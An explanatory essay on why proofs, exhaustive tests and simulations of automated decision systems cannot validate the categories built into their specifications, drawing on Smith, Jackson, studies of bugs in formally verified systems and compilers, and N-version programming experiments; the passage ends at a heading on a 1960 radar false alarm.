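# Validating the categories built into automated decision system specifications

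## What proofs, exhaustive tests and simulations can establish

An automated decision system is a machine or program that takes in data about a situation and acts or recommends an action according to rules its designers set beforehand. Such systems change traffic lights, help land aircraft, warn of missile attacks, rank patients for extra care and calculate welfare debts. They sort situations into classes, such as "landed", "hostile missile" or "high medical need", and treat every situation in a class the same way. The designers choose these classes when they write the system's specification, the statement of what the system must do.

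Verification checks whether a finished system's program and hardware do what the specification requires. Validation checks whether the specification, including its classes, suits the world and the system's purpose. In verification, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input, an exhaustive test tries every input in turn, and a simulation can reproduce years of use in a day. But these methods do not test the classes themselves, so a system can pass all of them and still go wrong because a class does not fit the things people meant it to hold.

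Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked on computing and philosophy at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre and Stanford University, presented this argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war in Budapest. He opened with a false missile alarm from 1960, raised when radar at an American warning station in Greenland detected the rising moon. One of his more everyday examples, a traffic light, is easier to analyse.

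### A traffic light that responds to metal

Smith wrote that computers running traffic lights rely on a model of traffic, including how long a vehicle takes to cross the junction and how much metal a car contains, because the detectors under the street respond to metal. He said the lights give cyclists trouble because bicycles contain too little iron to set off the detectors. He had also seen a tractor caught halfway across a junction because it moved more slowly than the timing assumed. He offered both as everyday observations, without measurements. A sensitive enough detector may well pick up a bicycle, but his argument holds if any one kind of road user goes undetected.

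Smith did not write out a specification for the light, so the one that follows is an invention, and its limit of 60 seconds is arbitrary. Its form comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is supposed to achieve. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates what the customer wants to be true of the world from what is true of it anyway, and both of these from what the machine must do. For the traffic light the statements are:

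- R, the requirement: every waiting vehicle gets a green light within 60 seconds.
- S, the specification: whenever the detector loop under the road senses metal, the light turns green within 60 seconds.
- W, the statement about the world: a vehicle is waiting exactly when the loop senses metal.

The relation that should hold between them is

W, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic, with no further knowledge of the surroundings. Jackson himself writes E, for environment, where W stands here. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of course slides from the University of Waterloo, write D, for domain, and call the relation the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

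S deliberately refers to metal rather than to vehicles, as R does, because in Jackson's scheme a specification may mention only the signals that pass between the machine and its surroundings. The controller receives a signal from the loop and switches lamps, but it has no contact with vehicles, so W has to connect the signal to them. Looking back on the work, Zave wrote that when it comes to requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

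W and S together imply R. Suppose a vehicle pulls up at the line. By W, the loop senses metal. By S, the light then turns green within 60 seconds, so R holds.

The controller is also small enough for a technician to test it in every possible condition. If it reads one sensor with two states, shows one of three lights and counts seconds from 0 to 60, it has 2 × 3 × 61 = 366 possible conditions.

If a cyclist arrives alone, the loop senses no metal. S only specifies what must happen when there is metal, so the controller can leave the light red and still comply with S. The cyclist waits forever if no car ever pulls up behind. All 366 tests still pass and the inference is still valid, but a valid inference guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. Here R is false because W is false.

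W contains two claims. The first is that whenever a vehicle waits, the loop senses metal. The inference uses only this claim, and the bicycle refutes it. The second is that whenever the loop senses metal, a vehicle is waiting. A steel plate that a road crew left over the loop would refute this claim, and the light would keep turning green when no vehicle was waiting. R would still hold because it doesn't cover needless green lights, though drivers on the cross street might reasonably think it should.

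| Term | Meaning | At the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A statement of what a system must do, written in terms of chosen categories and quantities | S |
| Situational category | A class of situations that the specification treats alike, with the rule for deciding what belongs to it | "Vehicle waiting", with the rule "the loop senses metal" |
| Implementation | The program and hardware that carry out the specification | The controller and its program |
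| Verification | Checking that the implementation meets the specification | The 366 tests, or a proof that covers them |
| Validation | Checking that the specification, its categories included, suits the world and the purpose | Finding out whether everyone who waits at the line gets a green light |
| Domain assumption | A statement about the world that must be true if meeting the specification is to achieve the purpose | W |
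| False match | A situation that the system puts in a category to which it does not belong | The steel plate |
| Missed match | A situation that belongs to a category but that the system leaves out of it | The bicycle |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for the quantity that matters | Metal over the loop, in place of people waiting |
| Construct validity | The degree to which a measure captures the concept that it is supposed to measure | How closely "metal sensed" follows "vehicle waiting" |
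| World model | A formal description of how the system's surroundings behave, for use in a proof or simulation | A simulator's rules for how traffic arrives |
| Independent check | A check whose standard of right and wrong does not come from the specification under examination | A person at the kerb who notes who waits, and for how long |

### Tying a formal term to the street

Whether W is true depends on what "vehicle" and "waiting" refer to, and logic cannot settle that. Jackson uses designations for this purpose. A designation is an informal rule, in ordinary language, for recognising the things in the world that a formal term stands for. For example, he ties the term Mother(x, y) to the rule "x is the genetic mother of y". With just "mother", readers would not know whether to count stepmothers and adoptive mothers, and with "natural mother", surrogacy would be unclear. Jackson accepts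 that every designation will have hard cases, because the world is not formal. The rule has to be good enough for the place and period in which the system will operate. For example, "b is a bird" may be adequate for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution.

Some convenient words should not become basic terms. Jackson's example is "flight" in an airline management system. It is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether one flight on a busy shuttle service can use two planes. He would take as basic terms events that people can recognise reliably, such as a particular plane taking off or landing, and define the other terms from those. The errors that remain in the rules for recognising these events limit the accuracy of any claim that the system meets its requirement.

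At the junction, the designation for "vehicle waiting" might be "someone entitled to use the lane has stopped at the line". The cyclist then counts, and the domain assumption W is false. If the designation is instead "a motor car has stopped at the line", W is close to true and the requirement R holds for nearly everyone it covers, but the cyclist waits exactly as long as before. The fault is now in R instead of W, and a proof that takes R as given cannot reveal it.

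Designers can also overlook the cyclist because of how they define a term. In Jackson's warehouse example, a stock-control system may define "expected stock" as everything that came in minus everything that went out, while actual stock is what somebody finds on the shelves. The claim that the two figures agree is a claim about the world, and a thief can make it false. If the designers had simply defined "stock" as receipts minus issues, the figures could never have revealed a theft. Similarly, if a specification defines a waiting vehicle as whatever the loop senses, W is true whatever happens in the street, and R means only that metal gets a green light, which is the same as S.

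Jackson traces part of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to a missing designation. An indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut while it was open. The indicator registered whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, and nobody had written down explicitly what "valve shut" should mean. Jackson calls this a contributory cause, and the evidence he gives doesn't support a stronger claim.

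### Smith's argument, step by step

Smith begins with the model of the problem that designers form before they write any program. The model includes some features of the world and omits the rest. A model for giving a patient a drug will probably include body weight and ignore taste in music. Smith doesn't object to this, because a model that left nothing out would be too complicated to use, and all thinking has the same limitation.

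The designers then use the model's terms to write a specification, which describes the result they want, and a program, which gives the steps for reaching it. For a milk round, the specification might be one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, and the program would list the streets and turns.

A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. The program and the specification are both descriptions based on the designers' model, so both omit whatever the model omits. If the designers' model of traffic has no bicycles, the program can still be proved correct, because the specification has none either. Smith thought "correctness" was a misleading name for this agreement between descriptions and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

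He thinks simulation does not avoid the difficulty, because people build simulators from models too. If the people who write a traffic simulator also assume that every vehicle sets off the loop, every vehicle in the simulator will set it off, and even a million simulated hours will not test W.

The finished system, however, acts on real streets and patients. Whether it does what people want depends on how the model relates to the world, and Smith held that nobody had a theory of that relation. Model theory, a branch of logic, instead concerns how descriptions correspond to models. He concluded that a proof of correctness cannot by itself assure anyone that a system will do what they intend.

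One of Smith's examples shows that a specification can fail to capture what the programmer wants even when the task is purely mathematical and the specification can't misdescribe the outside world. A programmer who wants a program to factor numbers specifies that, given a number C, it must produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, because the program returns 1 and C for every input, and 1 × C = C. The programmer then adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, but the next version returns −1 and −14, which also meets the specification. Also requiring A and B to be positive whole numbers would rule out that answer, but the program would then have no permitted answer for a prime number such as 13.

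Each fault came to light because somebody expected a different answer, and that expectation came from outside the specification. Smith also asks whose expectation should count. In his illustration, the people want peace, the president thinks peace requires a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and the order passes down through contractors and engineers until a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. The same question arises at the junction, where a traffic department may want to keep cars moving and a cyclist wants to get across. Validation compares a specification with a purpose, so somebody has to decide on the purpose first.

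### What verification can legitimately claim

The simplest argument for verification is that a proof can cover more cases than anyone could test. In Java, an ordinary whole number occupies 32 bits, so the largest is 2,147,483,647, and adding one to it gives −2,147,483,648. At a billion tests a second, trying every value of one such number takes under five seconds, but trying every combination of two takes about 585 years. A proof covers all the combinations at once. Thomas (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, made this point about overflow errors in answer to Derek Jones's objection that a proof merely compares two programs, one of which somebody has nominated as the specification. In the same discussion, Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, added that a specification is, or should be, much shorter than the program, and so should contain many fewer errors.

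A proof can be useful without covering everything. *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (Paulson, 2025) lists separate properties for a program that sorts records: the output contains the same records as the input, the records are in order and, if the user wants it, tied records keep their original sequence. Someone who proves these one at a time learns more about the program with each proof.

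For the traffic light, a proof could rule out a counter fault that freezes the light on red, for every possible history of the junction. The town would be right to want that proof, but it would not help the cyclist. Crocker's point about length does not help much either, because S is a single sentence with no internal errors, and the problem is what it leaves out.

In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) defends program verification against the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that it was impossible because nobody can prove how a physical machine will behave. Hähnle replies that Fetzer confused programs with code. A program is a mathematical object, and people can prove theorems about it as securely as about any other. Code is what runs on a machine, and it depends on memory chips, power supplies and much else. In Hähnle's view, the step from program to code is now so reliable that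 a theorem about the program is worth having.

Hähnle adds a condition that brings him close to Smith. The same few lines of Java have more than one mathematical meaning, because a reader may take their numbers to be true integers, which have no upper limit, or 32-bit integers, which wrap round. Although unlimited integers are generally incorrect, most verification tools let the user choose them because programmers do not expect the program to meet numbers near the limit. Whether that choice is acceptable depends on where and how people will use the program, its "application context", and Hähnle grants that economic, social or political motives may shape it. He concludes that the proof is beyond dispute, but that the choice of what to prove is relative to a purpose. Smith wanted to give up the word "verification" and Hähnle wants to keep it, but they would disagree little about the junction,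 where a proof that the controller satisfies S is certain even though somebody had to choose S.

Ladkin (1996) criticizes Smith in *Limiting Program Verification*. He agrees that a proof about a program does not generally guarantee that the program does what people intend, and says that almost everyone in software engineering already accepts this. But he denies that this is true of every system. If the requirement is mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, people can establish that the requirement is right and then prove that the program meets it. Someone still has to state the requirement properly, and Ladkin agrees that faults like the one in Smith's factoring example can be hard to detect.

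Ladkin also objects to Smith's remark that all abstraction does some violence to its subject. Calling a jacket red without mentioning its pockets leaves something out, but the statement is still exactly true. This seems right, and it applies to the traffic light, whose specification can ignore the colour of vehicles without harm. The fault is that its rule for "vehicle waiting" treats metal as a vehicle, so it gives the wrong answer when there is metal but no vehicle, or a vehicle with no metal.

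His most interesting objection borrows from George Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. If people could reach the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled it. Since they sometimes can tell, they must have some access to the world itself, and could in principle write a specification about it directly. This only partly answers Smith, who claimed that there was no theory of how models relate to the world, not that people have no access to it. Smith also described how acting on a model brings feedback about its quality. But Berkeley's point matters a great deal for validating categories. A person at the junction can see the cyclist without consulting the loop, but the controller can't, so the designers have to write S in terms of metal even though they can see bicycles themselves.

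Ladkin's exceptions include the drug dispenser and the missile-warning system, where he accepts that nobody may be able to establish precisely whether the system matches its users' intentions. A light that has to recognise vehicles is another such case. He does show how to keep a proof rigorous when hardware may break, by proving that either the hardware has failed or the system does what it should. If the system then misbehaves, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. Similarly, for W, one can prove that either the loop has missed a waiting vehicle or the vehicle gets its green light in time. The statement is also true of the cyclist, because the loop has missed him. The proof helps the town find the fault, but it doesn't get the cyclist a green light.

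### Proving the domain assumption as well

If W is the weak premise, it can be formalised and proved too, but each proof will rest on further premises about the world. For example, two premises together entail the half of W that the inference needs. W₁ is that every vehicle that waits at the line contains at least 20 kilograms of metal. W₂ is that the loop senses any 20 kilograms of metal above it. Somebody then has to establish W₁ and W₂. One might derive W₁ from the construction standards for vehicles and the premise that every vehicle on the road complies with them, but that premise also needs support.

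Godfrey and colleagues say that people prove things about a model by mathematics but show that the model is correct by empirical work. They conclude that the formula can never be fully formal, because W and R describe a world that is not formal. For systems built by machine learning, they add, S is informal as well. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise called confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought that mathematicians treat the two as identical while they work, and that this does no harm as long as they remember the difference when the proof is finished. He did not think computing was worse off in this respect than other applied mathematics. People usually have good evidence that their models of computers fit the machines, since they built the machines. For most other things, the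 evidence comes from using the model to predict what happens, which can justify a firm conviction but is not proof.

Engineers sometimes build something to remove the need for an assumption. Godfrey and colleagues discuss the requirement that a traffic light prevent collisions between vehicles on crossing roads. Specifying that the light never shows green both ways is not enough, because drivers must also obey the signals and cars must work properly. They suggest, not very seriously, steel walls that rise out of the road on red. The system would then depend on the walls and the power supply instead of on drivers' obedience.

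Smith doubted that anyone could list all such assumptions even for a refrigerator. A buyer might specify the inside temperature, power consumption, price and volume, and still receive a cold plastic bag, or a machine that flings things out when the door opens. The buyer might also reject a good refrigerator because it didn't stay cold with a toaster running inside it. People reading a contract fill such gaps with common sense. The programs of 1985 had no common sense, and a proof uses only its stated premises.

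Another proposal is to divide the labour. *Engineering and Software Engineering* recounts how Edsger Dijkstra, a founder of program verification, argued in 1989 for placing a formal specification between the software and the world to break the close connection between them. The paper argues against this, using radiotherapy as its example. Developers of a radiotherapy system have to consider how staff position and restrain patients, and whether the clinic ever mixes patients up. A specification can free the programmers from these concerns only if someone else on the project takes responsibility for them.

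The regress is still worth starting, because the statements further down are often easier to check. "A vehicle is waiting exactly when the loop senses metal" sounds like a fact about the equipment, but anyone can disprove "Every vehicle that waits at the line contains at least 20 kilograms of metal" by weighing a bicycle. Smith himself allowed that trying to prove a program correct is very useful because it forces people to spell out their model, and that the attempt brings many bugs to light even though the proof does not identify them. A designer who tries to derive R from S alone will find that W is also needed. Once W is written down, a colleague who knows about bicycles can object to it, but that knowledge has to come from outside the proof.

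### Where the standard of right and wrong comes from

When a technician tests the controller, the specification S determines what counts as a pass. For example, the technician sends the signal for metal and checks whether the light turns green within 60 seconds. The test can't include the bicycle, because the only inputs are "metal" and "no metal". In trial use, the light runs at a real junction and people judge it by what happens to them there. Smith observed that most programs are accepted because they have worked reliably for a good while where they are meant to be used, and he regarded a proof as at best additional insurance. He also pointed out that some systems, including the American missile defence of the 1980s, can never have such a trial.

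Trial use does not automatically provide an independent standard. Suppose the town runs the light for a year and then examines the controller's log, which lists each time the loop sensed metal and how long the light then took to turn green. The log shows no failures, because it records only what the loop detected, and the loop did not detect the cyclists. To find the cyclists the loop missed, the town needs a record that does not depend on the loop, such as a camera, a file of complaints or an observer with a stopwatch, and someone to judge that record by the purpose of the light.

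A check's independence depends much more on where its standard and evidence come from than on who employs the person carrying it out. An outside laboratory with no ties to the manufacturer does not provide an independent check on the category if it tests the controller against S, while one of the manufacturer's own engineers who cycles to work may well provide one. An independent check can also be wrong or find nothing. A traffic engineer who thinks of traffic as cars will see nothing wrong with W, and a trial on a road where nobody cycles will provide no evidence about bicycles.

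Smith's claim about simulation therefore holds when software scores the simulation by the specification, but it may not hold when a person judges the result. Suppose the simulator draws the junction on a screen, with cars, vans and bicycles, and the town's cycling officer watches. A bicycle stops at the line, the simulated loop doesn't detect it, and the light stays red. The software scores the run as a pass. The officer would call it a failure within a couple of minutes, because she judges it by what she knows about who uses the street and what the light is for, rather than by the specification. She can also notice what a simulation of her town leaves out, such as bicycles, and ask why.

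Jackson recommends a similar check on paper. He calls it vital to write down assumptions about the surroundings and validate them through careful study and discussion with domain experts. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research review, likewise finds that validating requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge. An expert watching a simulation can judge only what the screen shows, so it has to show more than the controller receives. If the officer saw only the loop's readings, a column of ones and zeros, she would have no grounds for an objection.

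## Errors left in programs that were proved correct or written independently

The fault in the traffic light was in W, the statement about the world, so proving the controller correct could not reveal it. Several groups of researchers have studied where faults remain in real programs after strong checking. Some searched for bugs in programs with a machine-checked proof, in which a computer has checked every step. Others had many people write the same program separately and counted how often the versions failed on the same input.

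### Bugs around a proved core

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent, and programmers often make mistakes when they turn such protocols into code. The developers of all three had proved that their programs keep the copies consistent, in a precisely defined sense.

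The researchers read the source code and specifications, and ran the systems on a simulated network and disk with faults that can occur in real ones. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They spent more than eight months on the search and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proved protocol | 0 | None |
| Unproved code that connects the proved program to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one arrived in parts |
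| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, another tool reported that the proof had succeeded |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program could never fail |

The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false domain assumptions. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchange updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. If a client sets a value to "NA" and then to "Request", and the network then delivers the first update again, the server reapplies it and the value goes back to "NA". The proof that Chapar keeps its copies consistent is valid, but like the proof about the traffic light, it relies on a false premise.

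One of the 11 involved code generated from the proved part of Verdi. A function lists the requests that a server missed while offline. When a server had missed more than 500,000, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The proof did not cover memory use.

The zero in the first row, for protocol bugs, matters as much as the other numbers. For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 bug reports from one year of work on four widely used systems without proofs. Twelve reports concerned the protocol, with at least one from each system. IronFleet, which has the least unproved code of the three proved systems, had none of the 11 bugs in connecting code. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a fault can survive in a proved component only if an error in the specification or the tools hides the error in the program.

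They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unproved systems are larger, have more features and have far more users to report bugs. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list message, objected that the proved systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. He is right that the study cannot show whether proof is the best use of a budget. But it is good evidence that proof removed protocol bugs from these three systems, although the search could have missed some.

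Fonseca and colleagues also built tests for the unproved parts. These tests repeat and reorder messages, interrupt disk writes and deliberately give the verification tools faulty programs. They detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers designed them after finding those bugs, so the figure doesn't predict how many new bugs the tests would catch. In *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022), Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues similarly propose testing automated vehicles by simulating traffic at the limits of each assumption behind a proof, but they had not yet tried this.

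### A proved compiler

A compiler translates a program from a programming language into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers for the language C. One was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. The researchers wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two compilers gave one answer and a third gave another, they suspected a bug in the third.

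Three years of testing compilers uncovered more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert also had bugs, but in different places. Six mistranslations came from its front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. In one case, a program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. The result should have been true, but CompCert's translation gave false because it failed to treat the comparison as one between signed numbers.

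Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One kind of PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a number, which allows values from −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. The proof could not reveal the error because it relied on the same description.

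Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle part of every compiler they tested except CompCert. This part rearranges a program to make it faster. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler in which Csmith found no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time.

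The experiment measures correctness against the C standard, the specification that all these compilers share. The standard lists 191 kinds of undefined operation, and Csmith avoids all of them because a compiler may do anything with them. One is adding 1 to the largest number that the ordinary integer type can hold. Several compilers of the time treated x + 1 as always greater than x, but also calculated the largest number plus 1 as the most negative number. A programmer may well find that absurd, but the standard allows it, so it would not count as a bug in any comparison of compilers against the standard.

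### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If one program may contain mistakes, a cautious buyer could commission three from separate teams and let them vote. This is N-version programming. If one version gives a wrong answer, the other two outvote it, so the system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, and each fails with probability p, the probability that the vote fails is

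3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

which is very small when p is small. But the calculation depends on independence. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each student tested his or her own version, and each version then had to pass 200 typical inputs. The researchers ran all 27 on one million further inputs, chosen to resemble what the program would meet in use.

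The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000 inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input much more often than they would if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

The average failure rate for groups of three voting versions was 0.00004. With p = 0.0007, the formula predicts about 0.0000015, so the vote failed roughly 27 times as often as it would have if the versions had been independent. It still failed only about one-seventeenth as often as a single version.

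Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students blamed the result on casual programming and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their versions had much lower failure rates than those reported in their critics' experiments. They had also concluded only that the assumption of independence failed for this problem. A NASA study of 20 versions and 921,000 inputs reached the same conclusion. Its average failure rate was 0.006 for single versions and 0.0002 for groups of three. The formula predicts about 0.0001 for groups of three, so the actual rate was about twice the prediction, rather than 27 times. Assuming independence evidently underestimates failure rates by very different amounts in different projects.

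When independently written versions of a program fail together, their programmers have often made different mistakes. Knight and Leveson found seemingly unrelated faults, in different parts of different programs, that caused failures on the same inputs. Some inputs require a calculation that is easy to get wrong in several ways. More testing may not help much, because the people who write the tests are likely to overlook the same difficult cases. In another study, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that cause these shared failures.

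Yang and colleagues, in contrast, never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. The two results are compatible because Knight and Leveson counted a shared failure whenever more than one version failed on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed, while Yang and colleagues looked for identical wrong answers.

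Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that tests cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently when the required reliability is very high. Suppose two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000. If they are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, so no test could run long enough to confirm that rate.

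The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with producing many versions of a program from one specification, because language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs. Versions from one model may fail together more often than versions from different people, because they all come from the same training, but this needs to be measured.

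### Writing the specification twice

Suppose a town commissions 27 traffic-light controllers from separate teams and has the controllers vote on when to change the light. Every team correctly implements the same specification S, which mentions metal but not vehicles. When a cyclist stops at the line, all 27 controllers may vote to leave the light red. Even perfect independence between the teams would not prevent this, because the fault is in the specification they share, and voting can only expose departures from it.

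The town might do better to have two teams write separate specifications, giving each only the purpose of the light. One team might write S, and the other might call for a camera that detects anyone who stops at the line. The town then compares what the two specifications require in a list of situations, including a bicycle waiting alone. The answers differ, which shows that at least one team has overlooked something or understood the purpose differently. Someone who knows the street has to decide which. A vote among specifications would be a poor way to decide, because nine teams might think only of cars while one remembers bicycles.

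Two specifications can also share a fault if both teams think of traffic as cars or forget to list bicycles. The teams should therefore have different knowledge as well as work separately. A cyclist and a lorry driver would probably make a better pair than two traffic engineers from the same department.

There is little evidence for using separate specifications. Knight and Leveson describe an experiment by John Kelly, who had 18 programs written from three specifications, one in English and two in more formal languages. The average failure rate was 0.27 for single versions and 0.20 for groups of three, a small gain. But Kelly used only 100 inputs, which he may have chosen for their difficulty, and nobody tested whether the versions failed independently. The experiment therefore can't show how much the separate specifications contributed.

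### Requirements errors in the field

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 87 software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo that were classed as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. These errors arose most often from the requirements.

The projects found these errors during integration and system testing, before deployment, so the study does not count accidents. Programmers will already have caught many plain coding mistakes while testing individual parts, so requirements errors probably make up a larger share of the errors found in these later stages than of all the errors in both projects. The study also covers only two spacecraft.

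The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentage breakdown by primary cause. The numbers of incidents here are calculated from those percentages.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
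| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

People often quote the 44% without saying that it represents 15 incidents. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) states that the analysis is unchanged from the first edition of 1995, so the incidents are more than thirty years old. HSE also used them to raise awareness, as examples of obvious, preventable defects, and such a collection may well contain more bad specifications than a random sample would. The data therefore do not support FMLink's conclusion that about three-fifths of *all* control system failures are built in before operation begins.

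Nancy Leveson, who co-authored the paper on the 27-version experiment, makes a much stronger claim in a magazine column quoted by the blogger egdaylight: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Her long experience in the field gives the claim some weight as an expert's judgement, but the quoted passage gives no sample or count to support it. The claim is also hard to test, because after almost any accident an investigator can think of a requirement that would have prevented it and then describe the accident as a failure of requirements.

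All three sources suggest that many serious faults begin before anyone writes a program, though none shows how many involve categories. "Inadequate specification" could mean a rule that confuses metal with vehicles, but could equally mean a missing alarm or a wrong temperature limit.

Some requirements are discovered only when a system runs in the real world. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, report that engineers of complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a robot arm designed to catch debris in space. Its engineers wrote 20 formal requirements and checked the system with proofs and with monitors that watched it run. The requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, but tests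 on a physical arm exposed gaps between them and what the hardware could do. The physical arm was a more independent check than the simulator, because the arm's limitations did not depend on anyone's description of them.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Language models now write many machine-checked proofs, as well as programs. A small checking program can confirm that such a proof establishes its formal statement, so a reader no longer has to follow the proof line by line. The reader still has to decide whether the statement means what its author intended. Anyone who hopes to prove an AI system safe has the same problem.

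Fonseca and colleagues document a good example in IronFleet, although people wrote its proof. Suppose IronFleet's servers keep a counter, and a client sends the request "add one", gets no reply, and sends it again. The first request may have arrived, so the servers need to recognise the second as a repeat and ignore it to avoid adding two. IronFleet's program did ignore repeats, and the proof confirmed that the program met its specification. Someone reading about the proof could easily assume that it covered this behaviour.

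The researchers checked by breaking the program on purpose. They changed seven lines so that the servers no longer ignored repeated requests, and ran the verification again. The broken program passed. The reasoning from this result takes three steps:

1. The broken program meets the specification.
2. The broken program can carry out one request twice.
3. Therefore the specification does not require that each request be carried out only once.

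This method is called negative testing. The researchers also wrote a tool that makes such changes at random and reports any that still pass. For the three functions they tried, the tool took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the handling of repeats.

Their other check was to derive a consequence of the specification and compare it with what they expected. They combined the specification of the servers with that of the counter, and proved that after a single operation the counter could be in any state. If a counter at zero received a request to add one, the specification would allow a result of 1,000. A reader can see that this is wrong without understanding how the servers work. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write the specification should write checks like this.

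IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification left out this guarantee, but they did not accept that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission and that the program using the servers could handle repeated requests itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether the theorem was mis-stated therefore depends on its purpose. Someone who relied on it to cover repeated requests would have been misled, and the comment is an easy and sensible remedy.

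The second specification bug, in Chapar, is simpler. An example program was supposed to check that whenever a user can see a post announcing a photo, the photo is there too. After confirming that the post said "Uploaded", the program mistakenly tested whether the post, rather than the photo, was empty. The test therefore passed whether or not the photo had arrived, and replacing one word fixed it.

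Another check is to try to prove the negation of the statement. In Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone thinking of ordinary subtraction might write that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 3 and the right side is 2, so the statement is false and its negation has a one-line proof. If a machine quickly proves the negation of a theorem that everyone believes, someone most likely wrote the theorem down incorrectly.

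This check finds statements that are too strong. It would have missed the flaw in IronFleet's specification, which is too weak, because the program does satisfy it. Smith's first specification for factoring is also too weak, because the answer "1 and C" always satisfies it. An automated prover that accepts any valid proof may quickly find such an answer, so a very short proof of a supposedly difficult theorem is a good reason to reread the statement.

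Negative testing finds statements that are too weak, but only if the program does more than the specification requires. IronFleet's program handled repeated requests, so there was code to switch off. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, says that formal specifications are rarely complete, and the program can easily have the same omission. The traffic-light controller has no code for bicycles, so the tool would have nothing to remove and would report no problem with S.

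## Two radar misidentifications: Greenland 1960 and Kuwait 2003

The traffic light's rule for "vehicle waiting" was too narrow because it left out a waiting cyclist. A rule can also be too broad and include things that don't belong. In missile defence, such a false match can lead somebody to fire. A false match occurred in the 1960 alarm that Smith described at the start of his paper, when nobody fired, and again in the Iraq war of 2003, when an American battery shot down a British aircraft.

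### How the moon met the criteria

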